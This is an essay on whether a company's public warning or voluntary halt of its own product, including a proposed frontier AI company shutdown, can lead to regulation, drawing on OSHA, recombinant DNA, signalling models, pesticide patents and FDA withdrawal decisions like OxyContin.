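# When a Company Declares Its Own Product Too Dangerous: Corporate Warnings, Voluntary Halts and Regulation

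## The question and the steps from a company's warning to a rule

Companies normally defend the safety of what they sell. Occasionally one tells the public that its own product is dangerous, and a few have also stopped making or selling it. People asked whether such steps could bring about regulation of chemicals, medicines, nuclear power, tobacco and facial recognition before they asked the same about artificial intelligence.

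In June 2026, the blogger Michael Dickens (2026) proposed in *A frontier AI company should shut down* that a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far) should close and say publicly that it does not know how to make the technology safe. His post lists earlier discussions of the idea from 2025. Dickens doubts AI developers' frequent reply that stopping is pointless because someone else will build the same thing. He thinks policy-makers might well act if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed and gave the risk of human extinction as its reason. He does not expect a shutdown to produce sensible rules by itself, but his argument depends on a claim about how governments respond, and past cases offer some evidence about that.

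### What a company can do

A public warning is a company's open statement that its own product or technology is dangerous. In a voluntary halt, a company stops selling, producing or developing a product or technology although no law or order requires it to. A company can do either without the other, and in practice companies' actions fall into at least five types.

The easiest step for a company is to warn and carry on. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies went on training larger models. A company can also ask for regulation while it continues, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it called for binding audits of frontier models before release. Developments Today's *Anthropic is shifting from transparency to enforcement* describes this change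 of position.

In June 2020, Microsoft instead said that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed the technology, which is a pause with a stated condition for resuming. Merck withdrew a single product, the painkiller Vioxx, in September 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and kept selling its other medicines. In an exit, the company permanently leaves the product line or closes down. IBM left general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, but it gave up only that one line of software, which is far from what Dickens has in mind.

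These acts differ in how much the company gives up, and so in how well an outsider can judge its sincerity. They also differ in what they leave a government to do. Microsoft made its pause conditional on a national law, so Congress could have ended the pause by passing one. A company that exits gives up more, so its sincerity is probably easier to believe, but it has nothing left to resume or withhold.

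### Five steps

For any of these acts to end in a useful rule, five things have to happen:

1. The authorities believe the company.
2. They see a reason to act now.
3. They have the legal power to act, or can get it.
4. The rule binds the company's rivals too.
5. The rule reduces the danger that the company declared.

The steps are separated here because past cases fail at different ones. Officials may suspect that a company calls its product dangerous because it was losing money on it. They may also believe the warning and still delay acting. A closure could serve as a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that moves a known problem up the political agenda. But if the company has already removed the danger from its own factories, demand for a binding rule may instead fall, an effect called substitution.

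The third step is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that a government that wants to act can. In mid-2026, it was far from clear that the US government could do so on AI. Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, describes a June 2026 executive order that created a voluntary framework for frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators. By its own terms, the order could not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or clearance before release. If a company had closed that summer and persuaded officials of the danger, they would still have needed a different legal basis to impose either requirement.

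The fourth step can fail through gap-filling, when a rival takes over the sales or work that the halting company gave up. A rule has no effect if it covers only the company that has already stopped. The fifth step can fail even when the rule applies to everyone, because legislators may regulate the part of the problem that is easiest to describe and leave the declared danger unchanged.

All five steps have to succeed, so the whole sequence is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each step has a four in five chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). These odds are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Even when a rule follows a warning, the warning may have played no part in it, because the agency was already working on the issue or newspapers had already reported deaths.

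### Routes to a binding rule

The time the authorities need depends on the route they take. There are unusually good figures for American workplace safety rules, because Congress's auditors have timed how long they take to make. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets standards for most private employers in the country, and its ordinary procedure has short statutory deadlines. Under the statute, as reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments for thirty days and holds a hearing if someone objects and asks for one. It then has sixty days to issue the rule or decide against it.

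OSHA took 39 months on average to go from a proposed rule to a final one, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), which studied the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. The average time from the first public sign of work on a standard to the final rule was 93 months, or seven years and nine months. The slowest standard, on construction scaffolds, took 19 years. The fastest, which revised exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants at once, took 15 months, but a federal court later struck it down because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Much of the delay arises because OSHA has to prove that the risk is significant and that each affected industry can afford and carry out the remedy, and because it has to expect a lawsuit.

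Outside pressure does speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court had set timetables for nine of the standards, and those took 55 months on average. Even so, a company that stops selling and waits for an ordinary rule can expect to wait years while its rivals keep selling.

The fast route is the emergency standard, a temporary binding rule that an agency may issue before the usual notice and comment. OSHA must find that workers face "grave danger" and that the rule is necessary to protect them. The rule takes effect on publication, and OSHA then has six months to produce a permanent one, a process that usually takes it several years. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down five of them at least in part. In the last of these cases, OSHA had projected that a lower asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 deaths. The judges found the projection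 too uncertain and thought that stricter enforcement of existing rules could achieve much of the same benefit.

OSHA then issued no emergency standard until 2021, when it issued two on COVID-19. Szymendera (2022), in *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)*, records that the agency withdrew nearly all of the first within about six months, and all of the second after the Supreme Court stayed it. The difficulty is partly specific to OSHA. OSHA's sister agency for mines issued five emergency standards between 1987 and GAO's report, and nobody challenged any in court.

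Companies that act on their own can make the necessity test harder to meet. In 2006 two unions asked OSHA for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that investigators had linked to severe lung disease among workers in microwave popcorn factories. OSHA officials told GAO that they could probably have shown grave danger. But manufacturers had quickly improved ventilation, lowered diacetyl concentrations and switched to other ingredients, which left OSHA with less evidence that an emergency rule was necessary. By April 2012 it had not proposed even an ordinary rule. Here voluntary action substituted for regulation by weakening the agency's legal case, however urgent officials or voters thought the problem was.

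If no agency has the power to make a rule, a legislature has to pass a statute, and there is no usual length of time for that. The White House proposed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1971, and it became law in 1976. Most bills never pass, and in the United States a bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress. A new statute often only authorises an agency to write rules, so the slow rulemaking procedure still has to follow. Agencies may also find it harder than before to extend an old statute to a new danger. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts may re-examine grants of authority to agencies generally after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

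Of these routes, only a treaty binds rivals in other countries, and each government that joins still has to apply it at home. The Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer counts as a fast treaty. Governments signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989, about fourteen years after two chemists published the first warning.

### Researchers who stopped: recombinant DNA

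Scientists have also halted their own work, though the best-known case shows the limits of comparing them with companies. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, and to have bacteria copy it. Some worried that the bacterium they were using, *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, might carry new genes for toxins or drug resistance out of the laboratory. The National Academy of Sciences asked the biochemist Paul Berg for advice, and his committee published its answer as a letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974.

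Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signers, some of whom had run the field's founding experiments, conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

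Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. NIH had its committee by October 1974. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines, with safeguards in proportion to the supposed risk of each experiment. On 23 June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that followed this approach. They required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out for the most dangerous class of work.

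The guidelines came 23 months after the letter, and the voluntary arrangement barely lasted that long. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" while towns threatened to regulate or ban the research themselves. As director of NIH, he had good reason to present his guidelines as urgent, but his observation is plausible because a pause without enforcement depends on everyone's patience.

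The guidelines were not legally binding. They worked because NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them, and other federal agencies soon applied the same terms to the work they funded. A university biologist who lost NIH support might lose the laboratory, but NIH had no such leverage over a drug company that paid for its own experiments. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* pointed out in 1978 that a researcher could escape the guidelines by taking private money. Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that most companies chose to comply. They had a reason to hesitate, though, because NIH had only a limited ability to keep secret the commercial data they submitted for review.

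The biologists got through the first three steps quickly for NIH-funded research but stalled at the fourth. In the spring of 1977, a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all recombinant research in the country. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that some federal legislation would follow, and Time's *Doomsday* expected it to cover previously unregulated industrial laboratories. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that many researchers had urged Congress that spring to set uniform national guidelines for institutions and industry.

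Once scientists saw the bills, they and their societies lobbied hard against the Senate version, which would have created a national commission of eleven members, six of them non-biologists. An early draft shown to leading scientists also carried heavy penalties. Members of Congress disagreed about federal pre-emption, that is, whether federal law should override state law and stop towns from setting stricter standards. Meanwhile, specialists in infection were arguing that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Legislators introduced twelve bills in the Congress of 1977 and 1978. Two of them, S. 1217 and H.R. 11192, cleared full committee, but neither reached the floor.

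Congress passed no controls in the 1970s, but Johnson found that several states and local governments had adopted rules. The National Library of Medicine, by contrast, says that no state or local control became law either. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in February 1977 that was slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines, according to Time. When NIH revised its guidelines at the end of 1978, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, took steps to have agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration use their existing powers to extend them to private research. In January 1980 a senator introduced a milder bill that would only have required private laboratories to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on that either.

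## What makes a company's warning about its own product believable

The biologists who signed the 1974 letter asked for a delay to research in their own field, and within three months NIH had set up the committee they wanted. Officials are likely to be warier of a company, because it usually knows more about its product than they do and stands to gain or lose money from what they conclude. Economists have modelled such situations since the 1970s, and their models show fairly clearly when officials should take a company's word and when they should wait to see what it does.

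### What words alone can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make, so a sincere and an insincere speaker could both make it. It can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver whose response to the sender's message affects them both. They showed that the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof but supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.

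An invented example shows why the messages are vague. Suppose a product's danger is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the company knows the value. An official wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants one that is looser by 0.1. If the official believed precise figures, the company would understate the danger by 0.1, and the official would learn to ignore the figures.

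The official can still believe a company that chooses between two vague messages. Suppose it calls the danger "severe" above 0.7 and "moderate" below. The official sets the rule at the middle of the range each word covers, which is 0.85 for "severe" and 0.35 for "moderate". A company whose product sits exactly at 0.7 would like a rule of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it does not care which word it uses. Companies above 0.7 do better with "severe" and those below do better with "moderate", so none has a reason to lie, and the official learns which range the danger falls in.

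Crawford and Sobel found that messages are more informative when the sender and receiver want more similar things. In the example, the official learns nothing from the company's messages once the company wants a rule at least 0.25 looser than the official does.

The direction of the company's bias also matters. Suppose the company wants the rule to be stricter than the danger warrants by 0.1, perhaps because the rule would hurt its rivals more. The dividing line then falls at 0.3, and "severe" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. The official would have chosen 0.5 with no message. Hearing "severe" moves the official to 0.85 if the company dislikes regulation, but only to 0.65 if it would welcome regulation.

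### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Political scientists reached a similar conclusion about advisers. In 1985 Randall Calvert modelled a rational decision maker who must rely on imperfect advice, and found reasonable circumstances in which they should prefer sources that share their leanings. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and explained why a leader might want a biased adviser. When someone who nearly always favours a policy recommends against it, the leader learns that something is badly wrong. A neutral adviser's objection is less informative because neutral advisers object more often.

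By this reasoning, an official should learn more when a chemical company calls its own solvent dangerous than when an environmental group does, because the group might well have said so even if the solvent were safe. But the official has to judge correctly which way the company is biased.

Audiences seem to trust people who have nothing to gain from what they say, and Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites a 1966 experiment as evidence. The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams attributed the same arguments about the courts to either a criminal or a respected public official. Some readers saw an argument for stricter courts and others an argument for more lenient ones. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for leniency, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for strictness.

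The criminal risked nothing by making his argument, however, because a newspaper interview was not going to lengthen his sentence. Readers responded to what his interests appeared to be, and a speaker can manipulate that appearance. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes companies that pay writers to pose online as delighted customers and to include typing errors so that they seem like ordinary people. A company that wants a rule for commercial reasons has a similar incentive to present its request as a sacrifice.

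In 2023, when technology executives were meeting senators behind closed doors and asking for regulation of their own industry, some critics argued that the leading companies wanted rules that smaller challengers would struggle to meet. According to Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), many computer science professors at leading American research universities shared that view. For anyone who holds it, a company's request for regulation is weak evidence of danger, because a self-interested company would make the request anyway.

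A company's support could even count against a rule. Voters who hear something bad about a candidate they like sometimes end up liking the candidate more. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) presents a model in which rational voters react this way, although researchers sometimes treat the reaction as a failure of reason. It occurs in the model because a suspicious listener considers the source's motives as well as the message. A legislator who thinks that a company is trying to shut out competitors might likewise treat its support for a bill as a reason to vote no.

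Public trust may not help a company much in winning support for restrictions on its product. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. Support for regulation was broad, and people who saw more risk wanted more of it. But people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. This is only a correlation, and the most likely explanation is that people who trust the companies expect them to behave well without rules. Still, warning the public may make a company seem responsible, and some people could conclude that it needs less supervision.

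### When an act says more than a statement

An official who cannot tell a sincere warning from a self-serving one can reasonably look at what the company does. The standard model for this comes from the labour market. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what an employer can learn from an applicant's education when the employer cannot observe ability directly. In his numerical example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Schooling does not change what either group produces, but *y* units of it cost the less able workers *y* and the able workers only *y*/2.

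Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who qualifies ends up with 2 − *y\**, which is less than 1 if *y\** is greater than 1. A more productive worker who qualifies ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is less than 2. For any requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers go to school, so the employer's belief about schooling proves correct.

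The same reasoning gives a condition for voluntary halts. Call the company's gain from being believed *B*. That gain might include a rule that binds its rivals, or credit with customers, staff and courts. A halt is a costly signal, one that only a sincere company would send, if

cost of halting a dangerous product < *B* < cost of halting a safe product.

There are two reasons to expect the first cost to be lower. A company that knows its product is killing people can expect lawsuits and perhaps a ban, so it gives up profits that it might soon have lost anyway. Its owners may also not want to kill people. Spence counts psychic costs along with money, and it seems right to do the same here.

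A large financial sacrifice makes a company's warning believable only if halting costs less for companies whose products are dangerous. Spence called this difference in cost a "critical assumption". If halting cost every company the same, whatever it knew about its product, a halt would not be evidence of danger. Spence also noted that a signal may track one ability and not another. Similarly, a company loses little by halting a dangerous product, but it also loses little by halting one that does not sell.

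The model also bears on how much a company has to give up. In the schooling example, a requirement of 1.1 sorts the workers as well as one of 1.9, and the higher figure only burdens the able workers with more schooling. Which requirement prevails depends on what the employer has come to expect. If officials would believe a company that stopped selling for six months at real cost, closing down would add expense without adding much credibility. Officials who have seen several empty pauses may reasonably ask for more.

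A company's reputation can also help make its warning believable. Spence studied job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty and have to signal by giving something up instead. A drug maker that will bring products to the same regulator for decades has a reputation to protect, so officials have some reason to believe it when it reports a problem, even if it gives up nothing by doing so. A company that is about to close has no future dealings with the regulator, so it must rely on what it gives up to be believed.

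### How far a warning should change an official's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of the sizes involved. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is gravely dangerous. Suppose also that a company would halt with probability 0.30 if the product is gravely dangerous and 0.01 if it is not. After a halt, the official's belief should be

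(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.77.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have dangerous products, and 30 of those 100 halt. If 9 of the other 900 also halt, then 30 of the 39 halts, or about 77%, involve a dangerous product.

Suppose that the company only issues a public warning and keeps selling. Warnings are easy to issue, so companies with dangerous products issue them with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. Among 1,000 companies, 420 would then issue warnings, and 60 of those warnings would be true. A warning therefore raises the official's estimate of the probability that the product is dangerous from 10% to about 14%.

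A halt is much weaker evidence of danger if companies also use it to excuse a commercial failure. Suppose companies with safe products halt with probability 0.10 because investors respond better to a safety concern than to poor sales. There are then 90 misleading halts and 30 honest ones, so the official's belief that a halted product is dangerous rises only to 25%. Even a sincere company is less likely to be believed, because other companies halt for commercial reasons. An official can partly correct for this by checking whether the product was making money.

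In this example, the ratio between the two probabilities determines how much each action raises the official's belief. The ratio is 30 for the uncontaminated halt, 3 for the contaminated one and 1.5 for the warning. In an industry where companies almost always defend their products, a warning alone could have a high ratio too. If companies with dangerous products warned with probability 0.2 and the rest with probability 0.02, a warning would raise the official's belief to about 53%. The first set of figures probably fits the AI industry better, because another such warning is no longer a surprise after the extinction statement of 2023.

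The official's starting point also matters. Someone who gives grave danger a 1% chance should raise that to only about 23% after the uncontaminated halt. A legislator who started there could accept that, under these assumptions, the company is probably sincere and still think the product more likely safe than not. Executives may also honestly believe that their product is dangerous and be wrong. If a company has no special evidence, officials have little reason to adopt its judgement, however much it gives up.

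### What a safer product tells a government

A company can also keep selling while it switches to a safer method or ingredient before any law requires it, which economists call over-compliance. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) explains how this can lead to regulation for reasons that have little to do with danger.

His model has two firms, a government and two periods. Each firm can use a dirty technology that harms the public or a clean one that does not but costs more. One firm is better at using the clean technology than its rival. Both firms know whether the clean technology is cheap or expensive, but the government does not. The government wants what is best for society. It would require the clean technology if it knew the technology was cheap, but it initially thinks the technology is probably too expensive, so it does nothing.

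In this model, the first firm gains from regulation even when the clean technology is expensive, because a rule would burden its rival more. It would therefore announce that the technology is cheap in either case, so the announcement alone is not credible. Its rival has no credible way to tell the government that costs are high. The first firm can back its claim by adopting the clean technology in the first period, while its rival keeps using the cheaper dirty one. The first firm loses profit for a while, but if the government then makes the clean technology compulsory, it earns the money back at its rival's expense.

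One of Denicolò's numerical examples shows when the government can rely on this signal. If the clean technology is expensive, going first cuts the firm's profit by about 44% in the first period, and a rule would then raise its profit by about 27% in the second. Going first is therefore worthwhile only if the second period counts for more than about 1.65 times as much as the first, for instance because it lasts longer. If the clean technology costs nothing extra, going first does not reduce profit, and a rule raises it by about 56%. So when the second period counts for less than that threshold, only a firm with low costs goes first, and the government correctly infers that regulation would not be too costly.

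If the future counts for more, a firm with high costs will sometimes go first as well. The government can then no longer be sure whether the firm's costs are high or low, so it may impose a rule that costs society more than it saves, or fail to impose one that would have been worthwhile.

In Denicolò's model, everyone knows from the start how much harm the dirty technology does, so a firm that over-complies signals to the government only that compliance is cheap. A firm could send that signal about a small danger as easily as about a large one.

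He illustrates the model with Californian petrol. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner fuel in the 1980s and asked the state's Air Resources Board to consider it as the basis for its 1996 standards. Arco supported the new rules, but the industry association strongly opposed them because it expected them to make refining much more expensive. A later study found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened, which suggests that Arco may have gained from its rivals' higher costs. That doesn't mean cleaner petrol was a bad idea, and regulators had evidence from a large refiner that it could make the fuel.

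Denicolò calls his conditions restrictive and does not claim that all over-compliance works like this. Some companies adopt cleaner methods because customers will pay for them. Others hope to prevent regulation, which is the substitution effect seen in the popcorn factories. A company's attitude to legislation helps to distinguish these motives, because a company in Arco's position may lobby for the kind of rule that others hope to prevent.

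To issue a rule, OSHA has to prove, among other things, that the risk is significant and that the industry can afford the remedy. A company that gives up a profitable product offers some evidence of the risk, and one that goes on selling a safer version offers evidence that the remedy is affordable. The shutdown that Dickens proposes would offer evidence only of the risk, since a company that closes has no safer version to show. Officials might conclude that the danger is grave but that preventing it means giving up the technology altogether, which is much harder for a government to order than a safer version.

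### Four tests for a company's warning

The models suggest four questions to ask about any particular case.

**What did the company give up?** It gave up the profit it could reasonably have expected if it had carried on. Past revenue can overstate that profit if the product was about to lose its patent, or understate it if sales were about to grow quickly. It also helps to compare the loss with the size of the company.

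A warning is easier to believe when outsiders can verify that the company really stopped and that the danger is real. Pharmacists can see whether a drug has gone from their shelves, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a software company has stopped work inside its own data centres. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A company that publishes trial data or lets independent scientists repeat its tests moves from cheap talk towards verifiable disclosure. Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx was easier to believe because a clinical trial supported it. Without such evidence, officials have to infer the danger from the company's behaviour alone.

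**Could the company quietly reverse it?** A halt that a company can end without anyone noticing costs it little, even if it looks dramatic when announced. In his main model, Denicolò assumes that a firm can return to the dirty technology if no rule follows. He notes that going first would be more expensive if the firm could not return, because it would be stuck with higher costs whenever the government failed to act. Demolishing a factory is expensive in the same way, because it is hard to undo. Publicity can partly substitute for physical permanence. Microsoft had publicly stated its condition for selling facial recognition to the police again, so returning to the market early would have embarrassed it, at least if somebody found out.

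A company's decision to halt its own product is weaker evidence of danger if the company stands to gain from the halt or from a rule restricting the product. The company may hold a patent on the replacement, sell a product that the rule would spare, or be better placed than its rivals to pay for compliance. It may also want an excuse for a failed product or protection from lawsuits. Any of these motives makes a halt more likely even if the product is safe. Such a motive does not show that the product is safe, because companies can also profit from restrictions on dangerous things. An official who finds one should put less weight on what the company did and more on evidence from other sources.

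## Companies that gain when their own product is restricted

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta said posed too great a risk to the environment. Syngenta had once held the patent on the pesticide and been its only seller. In *For Safety or Profit?*, Perlman (2019) uses the lawsuit to introduce a pattern she found across the industry, in which companies seek bans on their older products to make room for newer ones that are still under patent. Syngenta probably knew the pesticide better than anyone else, but officials reading its complaint also had good reason to distrust the warning.

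### How a rule can pay the company that it restricts

Economists had described the general mechanism twenty years earlier. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways for a large firm to harm its competitors. In predatory pricing, the firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market, and hopes to earn the money back later. A firm that can raise its rivals' costs may profit at once, even if every rival stays in business. Firms with higher costs produce less, so the large firm can charge more. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the large firm almost nothing.

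A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman's condition for this is that, at the firm's current output, the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost.

In an invented market, a large firm sells 60 units and many small firms sell a total of 40, all at a price of 10. A safety rule adds 1 to the large firm's cost per unit and 4 to the small firms'. Buyers take 4 fewer units for each increase of 1 in the price, and the small firms together supply 4 fewer for each drop of 1 in their profit per unit. If the large firm keeps selling 60, the price settles at 12, where buyers want 92 units and the small firms, earning 2 less per unit, supply 32. The large firm now receives 2 more per unit and spends 1 more, so its profit rises by 60.

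That gain depends on buyers having few alternatives. If they bought 12 fewer units for every increase of 1 in the price, the price would rise only to 11, and the rule would leave the large firm no better or worse off at that output.

Arco, the refiner that backed California's cleaner petrol, may have profited in this way, and critics have suspected the same of DuPont, which had substitutes for CFCs to sell, and of AI companies that ask for safety rules. But Salop and Scheffman's model cannot show that such rules are bad, because it includes only buyers' and sellers' gains and losses. It leaves out, for example, the benefit to a neighbour whose well stays clean because of a pesticide ban.

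### Products that have lost their patents

Syngenta's position was a special case. While a patent lasts, its owner can charge far more than the product costs to make. Once it expires, generic manufacturers can copy the product, and the price usually falls. If the original company has a newer, patented product for the same purpose, the cheap copies compete with the newer product too.

The company cannot solve this problem by halting its own sales, because the generic manufacturers would take over its customers. It needs a regulator to take the old product off the market with a rule that also binds its rivals, which many voluntary halts fail to achieve. It also has years of data on the product's hazards, which the regulator may be unable to get from anyone else.

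If a company's old product earns almost nothing and a new one would pick up its customers, the company gains from a ban on the old one. This is true whether or not the old product is dangerous, so the company's willingness to give it up is not evidence of danger.

Perlman tested whether companies behave like this with two sets of records on American agricultural chemicals, one of changes in regulations over two decades and the other of petitions for stricter or looser standards. She found that the rules had become stricter on older, less lucrative products, and that companies had lobbied for stricter standards on their own less profitable products. In her 2023 book, *Regulating Risk*, she also compared the companies' petitions with those from farm groups. The companies tended to ask for stricter standards on chemicals whose patents had expired and looser ones on chemicals still under patent.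 Farm groups were no more likely to seek stricter standards on the older chemicals than on the patented ones.

The companies' behaviour could have an innocent explanation. Old pesticides may simply be worse, and a company that has invented a safer one may sincerely want to retire its predecessor. But if age alone explained the petitions, farm groups should have turned against the old chemicals too. The comparison with farm groups weakens the innocent explanation but does not rule it out, because farmers like cheap pesticides and so are not neutral judges. Winslett's review *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk* (2024) notes that the link between a pesticide's age and stricter treatment held after Perlman controlled for other relevant variables. His main criticism is that she could confront rival explanations more directly, and that readers cannot tell how much of any particular trade barrier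 her theory explains.

A company may be able to get its old product restricted without issuing a warning. Perlman found that innovative companies had supported rules under which the government re-examines existing pesticides and treats missing safety data as a reason to restrict them. Under such rules, a company that wants its old product gone can decline to supply the studies needed to keep it on the market. It avoids the embarrassment of denouncing something it sold for years, and generic manufacturers have to pay for the research or lose the market. Campaigners and consumer advocates often supported stricter rules for their own reasons. Political scientists call this kind of alliance a Baptist–bootlegger coalition, after the preachers and illegal distillers who both benefited from bans on selling alcohol. Perlman found a similar pattern at the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets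 international food standards.

Open requests of this kind are much rarer for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received about 200 requests since 2000 to decide whether a company had discontinued a drug because of its safety or effectiveness. According to Winslett, Perlman identified nine in which the company behaved as her theory predicts, and in three of those the company got the decision it wanted. She suggests that fear for their reputations restrains drug companies. She also thinks that the harm a drug does is easier to trace than the harm an industrial chemical does, which may make the FDA harder to mislead.

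### How the FDA decides why a drug left the market

Those 200 requests exist because American law requires the FDA to ask why a company stopped selling a drug. Under a 1984 statute, a generic manufacturer can get approval without repeating the original clinical trials if it shows, with some exceptions, that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form as a drug on the FDA's list of approved products. If the FDA removes that drug from the list for reasons of safety or effectiveness, a generic manufacturer cannot use this route to copy it.

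If the FDA simply accepted the original company's explanation for withdrawing a drug, the company could keep generic copies out by withdrawing the drug just before they arrived and calling it unsafe. But if the FDA ignored withdrawals altogether, it might approve copies of a drug that the company had withdrawn because it was killing people.

Section 314.161 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Determination of reasons for voluntary withdrawal of a listed drug*, deals with both problems. It has the FDA determine whether a drug was withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons. The FDA may decide this at any time after the withdrawal. According to a 2025 FDA notice, it must decide before it approves a generic that refers to the withdrawn drug, when it has already approved such generics, and when somebody petitions for a decision. If it finds that safety or effectiveness was the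 reason and generics are already on sale, it starts proceedings that could end their approval too.

One company's voluntary halt can in this way become a binding restriction on its competitors without a new statute or rule. Two decisions from 2013 show that in practice the FDA does not ask what the company's managers were thinking, although the wording suggests that it would.

### OxyContin

In December 1995 the FDA approved Purdue Pharma's OxyContin, a tablet that releases the opioid oxycodone over about twelve hours. People who wanted the whole dose at once learned to crush the tablets and snort or inject them. In April 2010 the FDA approved a version that was harder to crush, and on 10 August Purdue told the agency that it had stopped shipping the old one.

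Companies and advisers with an interest in generic drugs soon asked the FDA to find that Purdue had withdrawn the original tablet for reasons other than safety. Purdue Pharma's *Citizen Petition* (2012) argued the opposite. Purdue maintained that the original tablet was safe and effective "when taken as directed", but that it had withdrawn the tablet for safety reasons, so generic manufacturers could no longer refer to it. These claims are compatible if safety includes what happens when people do not take a drug as directed.

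The FDA accepted that broader view of safety. Its *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) cites laboratory tests in which the new tablet resisted crushing, breaking and dissolving better than the old one. The new tablet also turned into a thick gel in water, which makes it hard to inject. Recreational users with a history of snorting drugs liked the new tablet less than the old one when both were finely crushed. Studies of actual abuse outside the laboratory, in the FDA's words, "suggest, but do not confirm" a fall in snorting and injecting.

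The FDA then compared the two versions and found that they relieved pain equally well, but that the original was easier to abuse by certain routes, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The agency removed the original from its list and refused to accept generic applications that referred to it. The finding came after 16,651 people died in 2010 of overdoses involving prescription opioids.

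This reasoning is sensible, but it allows a company to make its old product unacceptable by improving it just before copies arrive. The old tablet was no more dangerous in 2013 than in 2009. It failed the FDA's test because a less dangerous alternative now existed, and Purdue owned that alternative. The improvement was also only partial. The FDA expected the new design to reduce snorting and injecting but did not claim it would stop people from swallowing too many tablets.

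The timing suited Purdue. Karst (2013), in *"Opioid Spring" Blossoms*, pointed out that the FDA's decision came on 16 April 2013, the day an important patent was due to expire, whose expiry could have allowed generics. The FDA also approved labelling that day that described the new tablet's resistance to abuse. Purdue had stopped shipping the original 32 months earlier, but the patent was already holding back some of the copies, which probably made an earlier decision less urgent. The FDA formally ended its approval of the original that August, and Purdue waived its right to a hearing (FDA, *Purdue Pharma L.P.; Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application*, 2013).

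Officials should not have taken Purdue's word on trust. An affiliate had pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and patients about how addictive OxyContin was, and Purdue itself pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020. Those cases concerned its marketing, not its reasons for replacing the tablet.

### Suboxone tablets

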